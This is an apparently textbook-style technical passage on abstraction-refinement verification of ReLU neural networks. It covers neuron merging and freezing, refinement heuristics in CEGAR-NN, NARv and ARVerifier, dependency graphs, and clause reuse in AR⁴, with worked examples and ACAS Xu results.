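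Finding a sample that violates the property in the abstract network doesn't help much if the loop runs exactly as Elboher and colleagues published it. The loop checks the samples after each merge and, when one violates the property, returns the current network, including the merge that caused the violation. The first call to the solver then cannot prove the property, because that sample is a counterexample. Undoing the last merge before calling the solver would avoid this wasted call.

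### Replacing a neuron by a constant

Merging loses a lot of accuracy when the incoming weights differ widely. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced a second way to remove a neuron, which they call Freeze. It needs a lower bound lb(v) and an upper bound ub(v) on the neuron's value over all allowed inputs. NARv computes these with ReluVal, a tool that tracks ranges of values through a network. Freeze deletes all the incoming weights of v and sets its value to the constant

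c(v) = ub(v) if v is inc, and lb(v) if v is dec.

The neuron is still there at this point. A separate step, Propagate, folds the constant into the next layer by changing the bias of each neuron q to

b′(q) = b(q) + w(v, q)·c(v),

and then deletes v. Propagate doesn't change what the network computes.

Freeze is sound because it never lowers an inc neuron or raises a dec neuron. Unlike the proof for merging, this argument doesn't involve multiplying weights by the values entering the neuron, so freezing is safe in the first hidden layer even when the network's inputs can be negative, provided the bounds are correct. If a dec neuron is inactive on some allowed input, its best possible lower bound is zero, and freezing it at zero amounts to deleting it.

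In the three-neuron example, neuron 1 takes values between 0 and 1. Freezing it at 1 gives

1 + R(4x₁ − x₂) + R(2x₁ − 3x₂),

whose maximum is 7, the true value. No accuracy is lost at the maximum because all three neurons peak at the same corner, (1, 0). Freezing all three neurons would even give the constant 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, which proves the limit without a solver. At other inputs the frozen network is less accurate. At (0, 1), for instance, the original outputs 0 and the network with neuron 1 frozen outputs 1.

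Freezing works less well when neurons peak at different inputs. For example, R(x) + R(x) + 2R(1 − x) always equals 2 when x is between 0 and 1. Merging the two identical neurons changes nothing, but freezing one of them at 1 gives 3 − x, which has a maximum of 3. Merging therefore suits neurons with similar weights, while freezing suits neurons whose values vary little. In Liu and colleagues' example, merging two neurons raises the output at (1, 1) from 5 to 15, while freezing the first at its upper bound of 2 raises it only to 7.

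The bounds depend on the input condition P, so freezing becomes more accurate as the input box shrinks. Freezing is therefore well suited to robustness queries with a small δ.

### Why one set of bounds is enough

A merge in one layer can raise or lower values in later layers, so bounds computed on the original network may no longer hold in the abstract one. Recomputing the bounds before every freeze would be slow. The tool could avoid this by working backwards from the output, since a step in one layer never changes values in earlier layers, but this would restrict which neurons it could choose.

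Liu and colleagues proved that neither precaution is necessary. By their Theorem 4.12, merges and freezes applied in any order produce an over-approximation of the original network N, even if every freeze uses bounds computed once on N.

The proof reorders the steps. Freezing a neuron deletes its incoming weights, so it doesn't matter whether an earlier merge in the preceding layer changed them. Freezing also doesn't change the neuron's outgoing weights or the next layer's biases, so merges in that layer give the same result before or after the freeze. All the freezes can therefore move to the front, ordered from the last hidden layer to the first, without changing the final network. In this order, each freeze happens before any earlier layer has changed, so the original bounds are valid and the freeze cannot lower the output. The merges that follow cannot lower it either.

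For the same reason, Propagate has to run after the merging and freezing are finished. If it ran immediately after a freeze, it would change biases in the next layer, and a later merge there would compare different numbers. NARv runs it once, just before calling the solver, which also saves time.

Freezing a neuron at a bound computed before a merge can lower the abstract network's output, as a small example shows. Let a = R(x), b = R(1 − x) and q = R(a + b), with x between 0 and 1 and output y = q. Since a + b is always 1, the upper bound of q is 1. Merging a and b gives a neuron R(x + 1) with outgoing weight 2, so q becomes 2x + 2 and can reach 4. Freezing q at its old bound of 1 lowers the abstract network's output to 1. This is still correct because the original network also outputs 1 everywhere, so the freeze removes all the error the merge introduced. The theorem relates the final network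 to the original and doesn't cover the abstract networks in between.

### NARv's value-guided strategy

To choose between merging and freezing, NARv estimates the typical value of each hidden neuron as the midpoint of its range:

V(v) = ½(ub(v) + lb(v)).

It then repeats the following steps:

1. Find the neuron v with the smallest V(v), on the assumption that it contributes least to the output.
2. Estimate the loss from freezing it as L_f(v) = |c(v) − V(v)|.
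3. For every other neuron u of the same class in the same layer, estimate the loss from merging v and u into a neuron t as L_m(v, u) = ρ(v, t)·V(v) + ρ(u, t)·V(u).
4. Carry out the step with the smallest estimated loss and update the values of V.

The factor ρ measures the relative change in a neuron's incoming weights:

ρ(v, t) = Σₚ |w̄(p, t) − w(p, v)| / Σₚ |w(p, v)|.

Like indicator-guided merging, the strategy stops when a sampled input violates the property. It needs fewer comparisons at each step because it considers only pairs that include v. Since c(v) is one end of the neuron's range, L_f(v) is half the width of that range.

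In the three-neuron example the ranges are 0 to 1, 0 to 4 and 0 to 2, so the estimated values are 0.5, 2 and 1. The strategy selects neuron 1 and compares three steps:

- Freezing neuron 1 has an estimated loss of 0.5.
- Merging it with neuron 2 gives incoming weights 4 and −1. The factors are 4/3 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2, so the loss is 4/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.67.
- Merging it with neuron 3 gives incoming weights 2 and −2. The factors are 1/3 and 1/5, so the loss is 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/5 × 1 ≈ 0.37.

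NARv would therefore merge neurons 1 and 3, which gives a maximum of 8, although freezing neuron 1 would give the exact maximum of 7. The estimate is a sensible measure of *average* error, since this merge raises the output by an average of 0.36 over the whole input square, while freezing neuron 1 raises it by 0.92. But whether an upper limit can be proved depends on the maximum output, which is lower with freezing. The loss formulas also leave out the outgoing weights, so they can underestimate the importance of a neuron with small values and a large outgoing weight.

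### Similarity scores and better sample inputs

A more recent tool, ARVerifier, combines weights, bounds and sample values in one score. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, define the similarity of two neurons v and u of the same class in layer i as

S(v, u) = 2ⁱ · I(v, u) / (A(v, u) · W(v, u)).

Here I is the length of the overlap between the two neurons' ranges divided by the length of their union, A is the sum of the differences between their values over the inputs in X, and W is the sum of the differences between their incoming weights. The tool merges the pair with the highest score. The factor 2ⁱ favours layers near the output, because an error introduced early can grow as it passes through later layers.

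With (1, 0) as the only sample input, and leaving out the common factor 2ⁱ, the scores in the three-neuron example are 0.25 for neurons 1 and 3, 0.06 for neurons 2 and 3, and 0.02 for neurons 1 and 2. Ranking the pairs by weight difference gives the same order. If two neurons have the same value on every sample, for instance because both are inactive, A is zero and the formula needs a special case.

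ARVerifier also replaces random samples with the points visited by projected gradient descent, a standard method of attacking neural networks. The attack starts at a random allowed input and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the original network closer to violating the property, returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. In the three-neuron example, it would reach the critical corner (1, 0) from any point where at least one neuron is active, and these points make up seven eighths of the square.

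Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this change on two networks that classify handwritten digits, one with four hidden layers and one with six, with 256 neurons in each layer. With everything else kept the same, verification was faster on most queries with attack-generated samples than with random ones.

### Saturation against indicator-guided merging

Elboher and colleagues compared their two strategies on ACAS Xu in 2020. They ran CEGAR-NN twice on each combination of network and property, changing only the initial abstraction, and totaled Marabou's time on all the queries in the loop. The time limit was 20 hours. Saturation was almost always faster, although they had expected indicator-guided merging to do better because it should need fewer refinements.

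Their tentative explanation is that saturation produces coarse queries that Marabou solves easily, which more than makes up for the extra rounds of refinement. Later measurements support this. When Liu, Dong and colleagues ran CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu properties, the network after the initial abstraction had 986 neurons on average. That is far too many for saturation, so they must have used a strategy that stops merging earlier, which can leave the solver with a first query on a network about three times the original size.

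Networks merged to saturation also grew large during refinement. Among the runs that finished, the final network averaged 268.8 nodes, including inputs and outputs, which is 13% fewer than the original's 310. A saturated ACAS Xu network has at most 24 hidden neurons, so refinement must have added more than 200 on average. The average excludes runs that timed out, which may well have needed larger networks.

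Saturation lost its advantage in a later test on robustness queries. Liu and colleagues ran both versions of CEGAR-NN with a one-hour time limit, and the indicator-guided version solved more queries at all four values of δ. At δ = 0.03, for example, it solved 497 of 900, while the saturation version solved 368. On the queries that the saturation version solved, the final networks had 684 to 828 hidden neurons on average, depending on δ. Starting from 24 neurons helps little if refinement has to restore most of the prepared network. The two comparisons used different properties and time limits, so they don't establish which version is better in general.

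## Checking a counterexample and splitting neurons again

When the solver finds a counterexample x₀ for the abstract network, the tool checks whether x₀ also violates the property in the original network. If it does, the counterexample is real and the loop ends. Otherwise it is spurious, and the tool must select which merged neuron to split.

A false property doesn't guarantee a quick end, because the solver may return any input that violates the limit in the abstract network. Take the three-neuron network again,

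N(x₁, x₂) = R(x₁ − 2x₂) + R(4x₁ − x₂) + R(2x₁ − 3x₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and its fully merged version N̄ = 3R(4x₁ − x₂). With a limit of 6, the input (1, 0) is a real counterexample, since N outputs 7 there. But the solver might return (0.6, 0), where N̄ outputs 7.2 and N only 4.2. The loop would then have to refine the network even though a real counterexample exists.

### Scoring the neurons

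The tool keeps a record of which neurons each abstract neuron stands for. These are neurons of the prepared network, in which every neuron has already been copied into its classes. To refine, Elboher and colleagues take one neuron v out of its group and compute new weights for v and for the rest of the group. They choose v by a score that uses the counterexample:

score(v) = maxₚ |w(p, v) − w̄(p̄, v̄)| · |v(x₀) − v̄(x₀)|.

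Here v̄ is the abstract neuron that contains v, p runs over the neurons of the preceding layer, and p̄ is the abstract neuron that contains p, or p itself if it is unmerged. The first factor measures how much merging changed an incoming weight of v. The second measures how far v̄'s value at x₀ is from v's value in the original network. The tool splits off the neuron with the highest score.

In the fully merged three-neuron network, the abstract neuron has incoming weights 4 and −1. For the counterexample (1, 0) its value is 4, and the scores are:

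| Neuron | Incoming weights | Largest weight change | Value in N | Value change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4, −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The tool therefore splits off neuron 1 and leaves neurons 2 and 3 merged. The new network is

R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2R(4x₁ − x₂),

and its maximum is 9, down from 12. This settles the query "y exceeds 9.5": the solver now returns UNSAT, and it has handled two hidden neurons instead of three.

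The query "y exceeds 8" takes longer. The refined network still outputs 9 at (1, 0), so the solver returns SAT again. Splitting the one remaining merged neuron restores the original network, whose maximum output is 7, so y never exceeds 8. The loop has called the solver three times, and direct verification would have made only the last of those calls.

Splitting off neuron 2 instead would have avoided this. The network would have been 2R(2x₁ − 2x₂) + R(4x₁ − x₂), whose maximum of 8 is enough to answer the query. Neuron 2 scores zero because merging changed neither its weights nor its value. But the merged neuron takes its large weights from neuron 2 and uses them in place of those of neurons 1 and 3, so removing neuron 2 from the group makes the abstraction of the other two more accurate. The score misses this effect because it measures only how poorly the group represents v, not how much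 v distorts the rest of the group.

Splitting off one neuron at a time is also slow when groups are large, since fully separating a group of 50 neurons takes 49 splits. Elboher and colleagues planned to look for rules that divide a group into two parts of any size.

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* describes a more detailed score, which ARVerifier uses. The tool multiplies each change in an incoming weight by the value that the connection carries at the counterexample. At (1, 0), for instance, a changed weight from x₂ has no effect because x₂ is zero, but the simpler score still counts it. ARVerifier also considers the change in the outgoing weights, and it favours restoring neurons in earlier layers, where a correction affects more of the network.

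### Refining until the counterexample is gone

NARv doesn't pick individual neurons. It reverses the steps that built the abstract network, either splitting an abstract neuron into the two neurons that a merge had joined or restoring a neuron that it had replaced by a constant. Liu and colleagues rank the possible reversals by a profit function. For a merge that produced the abstract neuron v̄, the profit is

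P(s) = |Σₖ (vₖ(x₀) − v̄(x₀))|,

where the sum covers all the neurons vₖ that v̄ stands for. For a step that replaced v by the constant c(v), the profit is

P(s) = |v(x₀) − c(v)|.

The printed formula for merges has no inner brackets, but the sum should cover the whole difference. Otherwise, two identical neurons would seem to offer a gain, although merging them loses no accuracy.

In the three-neuron example, the profit of splitting the fully merged neuron at (1, 0) is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. The order of the merges determines which neuron the split separates. Indicator-guided merging joins neurons 1 and 3 first. If neuron 2 joins them afterwards, reversing the last merge separates neuron 2 and gives the network with maximum 8. Reversing a careful series of merges thus restores the more accurate networks that the tool produced earlier.

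NARv repeats its selection until x₀ no longer violates the property in the abstract network, and only then calls the solver. Elboher and colleagues note that removing a counterexample can take several splits, but their loop calls the solver after each split. For the query "y exceeds 8", the second call had to return SAT because (1, 0) was still a counterexample after the first split. Evaluating the refined network once at (1, 0) would have shown this with almost no computation.

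### Why the order of merging matters

After a split, the tool has to compute the weights of the new abstract network. Elboher and colleagues do this from the grouping alone, on the grounds that the order of the merges doesn't matter. They conclude that every refinement satisfies

N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x),

where N̄′ is the refined network. The order indeed doesn't matter within one layer, but it can matter when two adjacent layers both contain merged neurons.

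The earlier example of merging two adjacent layers shows the effect. Two inc neurons, u₁ and u₂, form the first layer, and two more, v₁ and v₂, form the second. The connections from u₁ to v₁ and from u₂ to v₂ each have weight 1, and there are no other connections between the layers. Merging the u neurons first gives a weight of 1 between the two merged neurons, and merging the v neurons first gives 2.

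Let an input x between 0 and 1 feed both u neurons with weight 1, and let both v neurons feed the output with weight 1. The original network then computes 2x. The fully merged network also computes 2x under the first order, but 4x under the second.

Suppose the tool used the first order and now splits only the u neurons. When it recomputes the weights from the new grouping, the merged v neuron has a weight of 1 from each u neuron, so its value is x + x = 2x. Its outgoing weight is 2, so the network computes 4x. The refined network is larger and less accurate than the merged network it replaced. It is still an over-approximation, so an UNSAT answer would be correct, but the inequality N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) does not hold.

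The loop would never refine this network, because the fully merged version is exact. With slightly different weights, however, choosing splits by the published score causes the problem. If x feeds u₁ with weight 2 and u₂ with weight 1, and the weights from u₁ to v₁ and from u₂ to v₂ are ½, the original network computes 1.5x. Merging the u neurons and then the v neurons gives 2x, so with a limit of 1.75 the input x = 1 is a spurious counterexample. Neuron u₂ scores 1 × 1 = 1 and v₂ scores ½ × ½ = ¼, while the other two score zero. The tool therefore splits the u neurons, and the maximum rises from 2 to 3.

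The table gives the maximum output for each grouping under both orders:

| Neurons still merged | Earlier layer merged first | Later layer merged first |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | 2 | 4 |
| Only v₁ and v₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Only u₁ and u₂ | 2 | 2 |
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the right-hand column, no split ever raises the maximum. This is true in general, as the formulas for the weight between two groups show. Let U be a group in one layer and V an inc group in the next. Merging the earlier layer first gives

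w̄(U, V) = max over v in V of Σ w(u, v), summed over u in U,

and merging the later layer first gives

w̄(U, V) = Σ over u in U of max w(u, v), taken over v in V.

For a dec group V, the minimum replaces the maximum. Under the first formula, splitting U requires a separate maximum for each part, and the two maxima can add up to more than the old weight. Under the second formula, the old weight is a sum with one term for each neuron in U. A split divides these terms between the two parts, so their outgoing weights add up to exactly the old weight.

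Splitting a group also changes its incoming weights and bias. Each part of an inc group takes maxima over fewer neurons, so its incoming weights and bias are no larger than the group's were. Each part of a dec group takes minima over fewer neurons, so they are no smaller. The coarser network is therefore like the refined one with the two parts merged, using incoming weights that raise an inc neuron, or lower a dec neuron, at least as much as the merge rule requires. The proof that merging never lowers the output applies again, so N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) for any split the tool chooses.

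Merging later layers first gives a coarser start, with a maximum of 4 instead of 2 in the example. A tool could instead merge earlier layers first and accept that refinement occasionally makes the bound worse. But it would lose the guarantee that refinement never raises the output. That guarantee ensures that an input ruled out by one refinement never returns as a counterexample, and methods for keeping solver results between rounds also rely on it.

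Elboher and colleagues' 2022 work on residual reasoning avoids the problem in another way. Each refinement undoes the most recent merge, so the tool goes back through the same networks it built while merging. Their output can only fall or stay the same as the tool goes back. But the counterexample then has no influence on which neuron the tool splits, so Pulina and Tacchella would have called this refinement "counterexample triggered".

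### NARv's dependency graph

Cancelling only the most recent merge is stricter than necessary, because merges in layers far apart don't affect each other's weights. Liu and colleagues therefore record which steps depend on which. They first arrange the steps in the order that they used to justify a single set of bounds: all the freezes, from the last hidden layer back to the first, and then all the merges in the order in which the tool made them. A step s depends on a preceding step t in any of these cases:

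- t froze a neuron in a layer closer to the output than the layer of s.
- s and t are merges, and t produced one of the two neurons that s merged.
- s and t are merges in adjacent layers.

The dependency graph has one node for each step and an arrow from each step to every step it depends on. NARv may reverse a step only if no arrow from a remaining step points to it. Liu and colleagues state in Theorem 5.3 that the resulting network satisfies N(x) ≤ N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x.

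This is because such a step can move to the end of the sequence without changing the abstract network. If it is a merge, reversing it removes the last merge, which cannot raise the output. If it is a freeze, no steps remain in the layers before it. The frozen neuron would therefore have the same value as in the original network, so its bound is valid and restoring it cannot raise the output either.

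The rule for freezes matters in the earlier example, where a = R(x), b = R(1 − x) and q = R(a + b). Merging a and b raised the maximum output from 1 to 4, and freezing q at 1 brought it back down. Restoring q while a and b are still merged would raise the maximum output to 4 again. In the graph, the merge of a and b depends on the freeze of q, so the tool must split a and b before restoring q.

In the example with the u and v neurons, suppose NARv merged the u neurons first. The merge of the v neurons then depends on that merge, so NARv has to split the v neurons first. With the second set of weights, the maximum stays at 2 after this split and then falls to 1.5, and NARv never builds the network with maximum 3.

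The graph also rules out some useful refinements. If the tool merges the v neurons first, the maximum starts at 4 and the graph allows only the u neurons to be split, which lowers it to 3. Splitting the v neurons instead would be just as safe and would lower it to 2. The effect can be much larger in a deep network. A tool that merged one layer at a time, from the last hidden layer back to the first, would have to restore the whole first hidden layer before it could split anything in the second. On ACAS Xu with two classes, that means restoring up to 100 neurons, even if the counterexample came from a bad merge in the last hidden layer.

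ARVerifier doesn't use the graph, which its developers also criticise for limiting the choice of refinements. It tends to merge later layers first and restore earlier layers first, which roughly reverses the order of merging. But this is only a preference built into the scores, so it doesn't guarantee that the output never rises. The ARVerifier paper states the inequality without proving it. A tool that only merges neurons could guarantee that the output never rises and still allow any choice of refinement if it always computed the weights with the later layers merged first. A tool that also freezes neurons would still need a rule for restoring them.

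### Why the loop ends

Let m be the number of merges and freezes in the initial abstraction. Each refinement reverses at least one of them and the loop adds no new ones, so after at most m refinements the abstract network computes the same function as the original. The loop then ends after at most m + 1 calls to the solver, as long as every call finishes. This limit holds even if some refinements raise the output and make the bound worse. Cohen and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that their extension of CEGAR-NN terminates.

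For ACAS Xu, merging to saturation with four classes can reduce 1,200 hidden neurons to 24, which takes 1,176 merges. If every refinement splits off one neuron, the loop may need up to 1,177 solver calls.

The proof also assumes the tool always finds something to split, and the published selection rules don't quite ensure this. Both rules start with a best score of zero and accept only a higher one. Elboher and colleagues' score compares weights but not biases, so two merged neurons that differ only in their biases would both score zero, unless the tool treats the bias as another incoming weight.

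NARv's rule has a similar gap. In the first version of the u and v example, if the v neurons are merged first and the limit is 3, the merged network outputs 4 at x = 1. The original outputs 2, so the counterexample is spurious. The graph allows only the u neurons to be split, but they are identical, so splitting them has zero profit. Taken literally, the rule selects nothing, and the counterexample stays. The tool has to accept this zero-profit step before it can split the v neurons and remove the error. Accepting such steps is enough to close the gap, because no other step depends on the last one in the sequence, so that step is always available.

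### The worst case

Elboher and colleagues write that the abstract network eventually becomes identical to N, which in their algorithm is the prepared network rather than the original. For ACAS Xu, the last query can therefore involve up to 1,200 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original network. NARv uses two classes, so its limit is 600.

The extra neurons don't change the function the network computes. Once every merge has been undone, all copies of a neuron have the same value, so they are active or inactive together, and the 1,200 neurons have no more possible activation patterns than the original 300. A solver that doesn't recognise the copies may still split on each of them separately. Sending the original network to the solver instead avoids this and gives the same answer.

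A tool can also start removing the copies earlier. Once the first few hidden layers are fully restored, the copies of each neuron in those layers have equal values again, so the tool can rejoin them while leaving the later layers merged. This doesn't work in a layer after a merged one, because merging raises the value of a neuron's inc copy and lowers that of its dec copy, so the two may differ.

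In practice, refinement often produces an abstract network larger than the original. In Liu and colleagues' test of CEGAR-NN's two versions, the indicator-guided version settled its queries on networks with 860 to 887 hidden neurons on average, nearly three times the original size. Even so, size alone is an unreliable guide to when to stop refining. In one of Elboher and colleagues' experiments, the final networks averaged 385 nodes, compared with 310 in the original, yet the loop was still much faster than Marabou on its own.

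The method can be slower than direct verification even on a tiny network. Cohen and colleagues give an example with an input between 20 and 21 and two hidden neurons, which computes 3R(10x) + 4R(x). Its output is at most 714, below the limit of 800. The merged network computes 7R(10x), which is at least 1,400, so any counterexample the solver returns is spurious. A single split restores the original network, which the solver must then verify anyway, so the first solver call was wasted.

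### What the solver must provide

The loop's guarantees depend on the solver. An UNSAT answer is correct if the solver is sound, meaning it never reports UNSAT when a solution exists. For the loop to settle every query, the solver must also be complete, meaning it always proves UNSAT or returns a counterexample if given enough time. Marabou is sound and complete in principle, but a time limit can stop it on a hard query.

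Some faster verifiers only compute bounds on the output and may end without an answer. If such a verifier proves the limit for an abstract network, the proof also holds for the original. If it fails, it may not provide a counterexample to check or to use in the scores. The tool could split neurons by another rule and try again, but the verifier might still fail even after the tool has undone every merge. Elboher and colleagues accept this as a possible trade-off for speed, while ARVerifier requires a complete solver that can produce counterexamples.

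## Reusing the solver's work after a refinement

After each refinement, the solver normally searches the new network from scratch. The property is the same, and the network differs from the previous one only in the neurons the tool has just split, so the solver repeats much of its earlier work. On ACAS Xu, this can happen in more than a thousand successive calls. In their 2022 paper, Elboher and colleagues carry some of the solver's findings over to the next round, a technique they call residual reasoning.

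The findings worth keeping come from the branches that the solver closed by deriving a contradiction before it reached the spurious counterexample. If it had closed half of the search tree by then, it would normally have to close much the same half again in the refined network. If it found the counterexample in the first branch, it has nothing to reuse.

### Storing closed branches as clauses

Give each neuron a Boolean variable r that is true when the neuron is active and false when it is inactive. A clause is a list of such conditions, at least one of which must hold. An example from the paper is

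r₁ ∨ ¬r₂ ∨ ¬r₃,

which means that neuron 1 is active, or neuron 2 is inactive, or neuron 3 is inactive. If the solver has already assumed that neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 is active, only the third condition can still hold. The solver can then set neuron 3 to inactive without a case split. This step is known as unit propagation.

Elboher and colleagues write Γ for the set of clauses they pass from one round to the next. Γ is valid for a query if every solution of the query satisfies every clause in Γ. Unit propagation with a valid Γ never removes a solution, so the solver remains sound.

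Every closed branch yields a clause. If assuming neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive leads to a contradiction, the clause is ¬r₁ ∨ r₂. This clause is valid for the network in which the solver found it, but in the refined network a merged neuron has become two, and neurons in later layers may have different values for the same input. Reusing the clause therefore requires translating it and proving that the translated clause is valid for the refined network.

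### An example with a limit of 14

Elboher and colleagues' example is a network with two hidden layers and two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Its output must not exceed 14. The abstract network merges two pairs of neurons in the second hidden layer. One pair, v₁ and v₂, becomes the inc neuron v̄.

Suppose the solver first assumes that v̄ is active and closes that branch. It then assumes that v̄ is inactive and finds the input (0, 1), where the abstract network outputs 16. The original network outputs only 9 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool splits v̄ back into v₁ and v₂ and gives the solver the clause

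¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂.

The two restored neurons cannot both be active in a solution, so once the solver assumes that v₁ is active, it can set v₂ to inactive.

To see why, suppose that some input x exceeded the limit in the refined network with both neurons active. The abstract network's output is at least as high, so x would exceed the limit there too. The layers before v̄ are the same in both networks, so they produce the same values for x. In this example, v̄ and v₁ have the same weighted sum, three times the output of one earlier neuron minus the output of another. Since v₁ is active, v̄ is too. Then x would be a solution in the branch that the solver had closed, which is impossible.

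### The theorem and its guard conditions

The general theorem covers a single refinement that undoes the most recent merge. Splitting v̄ into v₁ and v₂ turns the abstract network N̄ into the refined network N̄′.

- If v̄ is inc and the solver closed the branch in which v̄ is active, the clause ¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂ is valid for N̄′.
- If v̄ is dec and the solver closed the branch in which v̄ is inactive, the clause r₁ ∨ r₂ is valid for N̄′.

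The closed branch usually contains other assumptions too, so the solver may use the clause only where the two searches are sufficiently alike. Elboher and colleagues state three guard conditions:

1. The solver has made the same case splits in both searches for all neurons in earlier layers and for the other neurons in the layer of v̄.
2. The splits on v₁ and v₂ correspond to the split on v̄.
3. In all later layers, the solver has split on every inc neuron and set it to active, and has split on every dec neuron and set it to inactive.

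Any input x violates some constraint in the closed branch of N̄, and the proof shows that x also violates a corresponding constraint in N̄′. If x breaks the input condition, it does so in both networks. The output of N̄′ is never higher than that of N̄, so if the output of N̄ is within the limit, the output of N̄′ is too. Neurons in earlier layers have the same values in both networks.

When refinement splits an inc neuron v̄ into v₁ and v₂, Elboher and colleagues prove that if v̄ has a negative weighted sum, at least one of v₁ and v₂ does too, so they cannot both be active. In later layers, refinement can only lower the values of inc neurons and raise those of dec neurons. An inc neuron that could not be active in N̄ therefore still cannot be active in N̄′, and a dec neuron that could not be inactive still cannot be inactive.

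The argument would fail if the closed branch had assumed a later inc neuron to be *inactive*. Refinement lowers that neuron's value, so an input that made it active in N̄ may make it inactive in N̄′. Such an input belongs to the corresponding branch in N̄′, where it could be a solution, even though it was outside the closed branch in N̄.

Like the merge rule, the proof requires the values entering v̄ to be non-negative. Suppose v₁ has incoming weights 1 and −2, and v₂ has −2 and 1. The merged inc neuron has weights 1 and 1. For the values (−1, −1), its weighted sum is −2, while v₁ and v₂ each have a weighted sum of 1. In the first hidden layer, an unshifted negative input could therefore produce an invalid clause, and the solver might skip a branch that contains a real counterexample. The paper's test for whether two neurons may merge makes no exception for that layer.

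### Why pruning is often unavailable

The third guard condition is very hard to satisfy for a neuron far from the output. In an ACAS Xu network merged to saturation, a neuron in the second hidden layer has up to 16 neurons after it, four in each remaining hidden layer. Each of them must be in a prescribed phase, so with 16 neurons only one of 65,536 combinations satisfies the condition. The number of later neurons grows as the tool undoes merges. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the condition is empty, as in the example with limit 14.

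The first condition depends on how the solver chooses its splits. A solver usually splits on the neuron that currently looks most useful, and refining the network can change which neuron that is. The searches before and after refinement may then split on different neurons, even where the same argument would close both branches.

The clauses also weaken with repeated refinement. Each time the tool splits an inc neuron, it replaces the condition ¬r in the stored clauses with ¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂. Once it has split a group of 50 neurons into single neurons, the original condition has become a disjunction of 50 conditions. Even if the clause contains nothing else, it forces a neuron to be inactive only after the solver has set the other 49 to active.

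Another practical drawback of residual reasoning is that it requires changes to the solver. The basic loop only gives the solver a network and a property and reads the answer. With residual reasoning, the solver has to record its splits, save a clause whenever a branch closes, and check the guards and apply the clauses during its search. Elboher and colleagues built these steps into the Reluplex procedure that Marabou then used, and called the result AR⁴. After every split and every closed branch, AR⁴ looks for a clause it can apply. Marabou has since replaced that procedure, so its current search would need its own version of this code.

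### A stronger clause than the published one

The merge rule supports a stronger conclusion, which Elboher and colleagues do not draw. The proof that merging is sound shows that when an inc neuron v̄ has non-negative incoming values, its weighted sum is at least as large as that of either part, v₁ or v₂. So if the sum for v̄ is negative, the sums for both parts are negative too. Equivalently, if either part is active, v̄ is active.

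So if the solver closed the branch in which v̄ is active, it can exclude "v₁ active" and "v₂ active" separately. The published clause excludes only the case where both are active:

| v₁ | v₂ | Published clause | Separate exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Excluded | Excluded |
| Active | Inactive | Possible | Excluded |
| Inactive | Active | Possible | Excluded |
| Inactive | Inactive | Possible | Possible |

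For a dec neuron the inequalities are reversed. If the solver closed the branch with v̄ inactive, both v₁ and v₂ must be active, whereas the published clause requires only one of them to be. The paper's own example supports this, since its proof that v̄ is active uses only the fact that v₁ is active, not the phase of v₂.

The guard conditions can also be looser. Suppose the closed branch of N̄ assumed that the inc neuron v̄ was active, along with some other phases. Then the branch of N̄′ that assumes v₁ is active and keeps the other phases has no solution, provided that every assumption about a later neuron is "active" for an inc neuron or "inactive" for a dec neuron.

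To prove this, suppose x were a solution in that branch, and run x through N̄. Earlier neurons and the rest of the layer have the same values in both networks, so the assumptions about them still hold. The neuron v̄ is active because v₁ is. Merging can only raise later inc neurons and lower later dec neurons, so their assumed phases hold too. The output of N̄ is at least that of N̄′, so it also exceeds the limit. So x is a solution in the closed branch, which is a contradiction. The same proof works for v₂.

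Later neurons that the closed branch made no assumption about can now be in either phase or undecided. The new branch may also contain extra splits, since these only narrow it. For a neuron in the second hidden layer, the solver no longer has to fix all 16 later neurons before using a clause.

A tool could store the stronger result without rewriting its clauses. It would keep the variable r̄ for the merged neuron and add the rules that r₁ implies r̄ and r₂ implies r̄. When the solver assumes v₁ is active, unit propagation makes r̄ true, and the old clause applies as before. A group of 50 neurons would need 50 short rules, one for each neuron. The tool would still have to discard clauses from branches that do not meet the condition on later neurons.

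The same inequality also shows which refinements achieve nothing. Suppose the solver closed the branch "v̄ active" with no other assumptions. Every counterexample in N̄ then has v̄ inactive, so v₁ and v₂ are inactive too, and splitting v̄ doesn't change the output at that input. The output of N̄ is never lower than that of N̄′, so every counterexample in N̄′ is also one in N̄, and the two networks have exactly the same counterexamples.

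This happens in the example with limit 14. Splitting v̄ doesn't change the output of 16 at (0, 1), because the whole error of 7 comes from the other merged pair. The solver would have to return SAT again, so the tool could skip that call and split the other pair immediately. The stored result still helps with the final query on the original network, where both v₁ and v₂ must be inactive in any solution.

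### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues compared AR⁴ with CEGAR-NN, which starts each search from scratch. They tested 20 robustness and four safety properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, for 1,080 queries in total. Each query ran on a single processor core with a two-hour limit. In the table, the first number in each pair is for AR⁴ and the second for CEGAR-NN.

| | 900 robustness queries | 180 safety queries | All 1,080 |
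|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 95 / 116 | 7 / 9 | 102 / 125 |
| Queries solved faster | 160 / 95 | 28 / 24 | 188 / 119 |
| Queries only this tool solved | 26 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 28 / 5 |
| Average search states visited | 6.08 / 7.65 | 3.57 / 4.98 | 5.63 / 7.18 |

AR⁴ had 18% fewer timeouts than the simpler tool and visited 21.5% fewer search states. But on about 70% of the queries, the two tools finished within five seconds of each other or both timed out. The simpler tool did better on 119 queries, partly because of AR⁴'s bookkeeping, which took an average of 82 seconds out of a total of 885. Elboher and colleagues hoped to reduce this time with watched literals, a standard technique that lets a solver find the clauses it can apply without scanning all of them.

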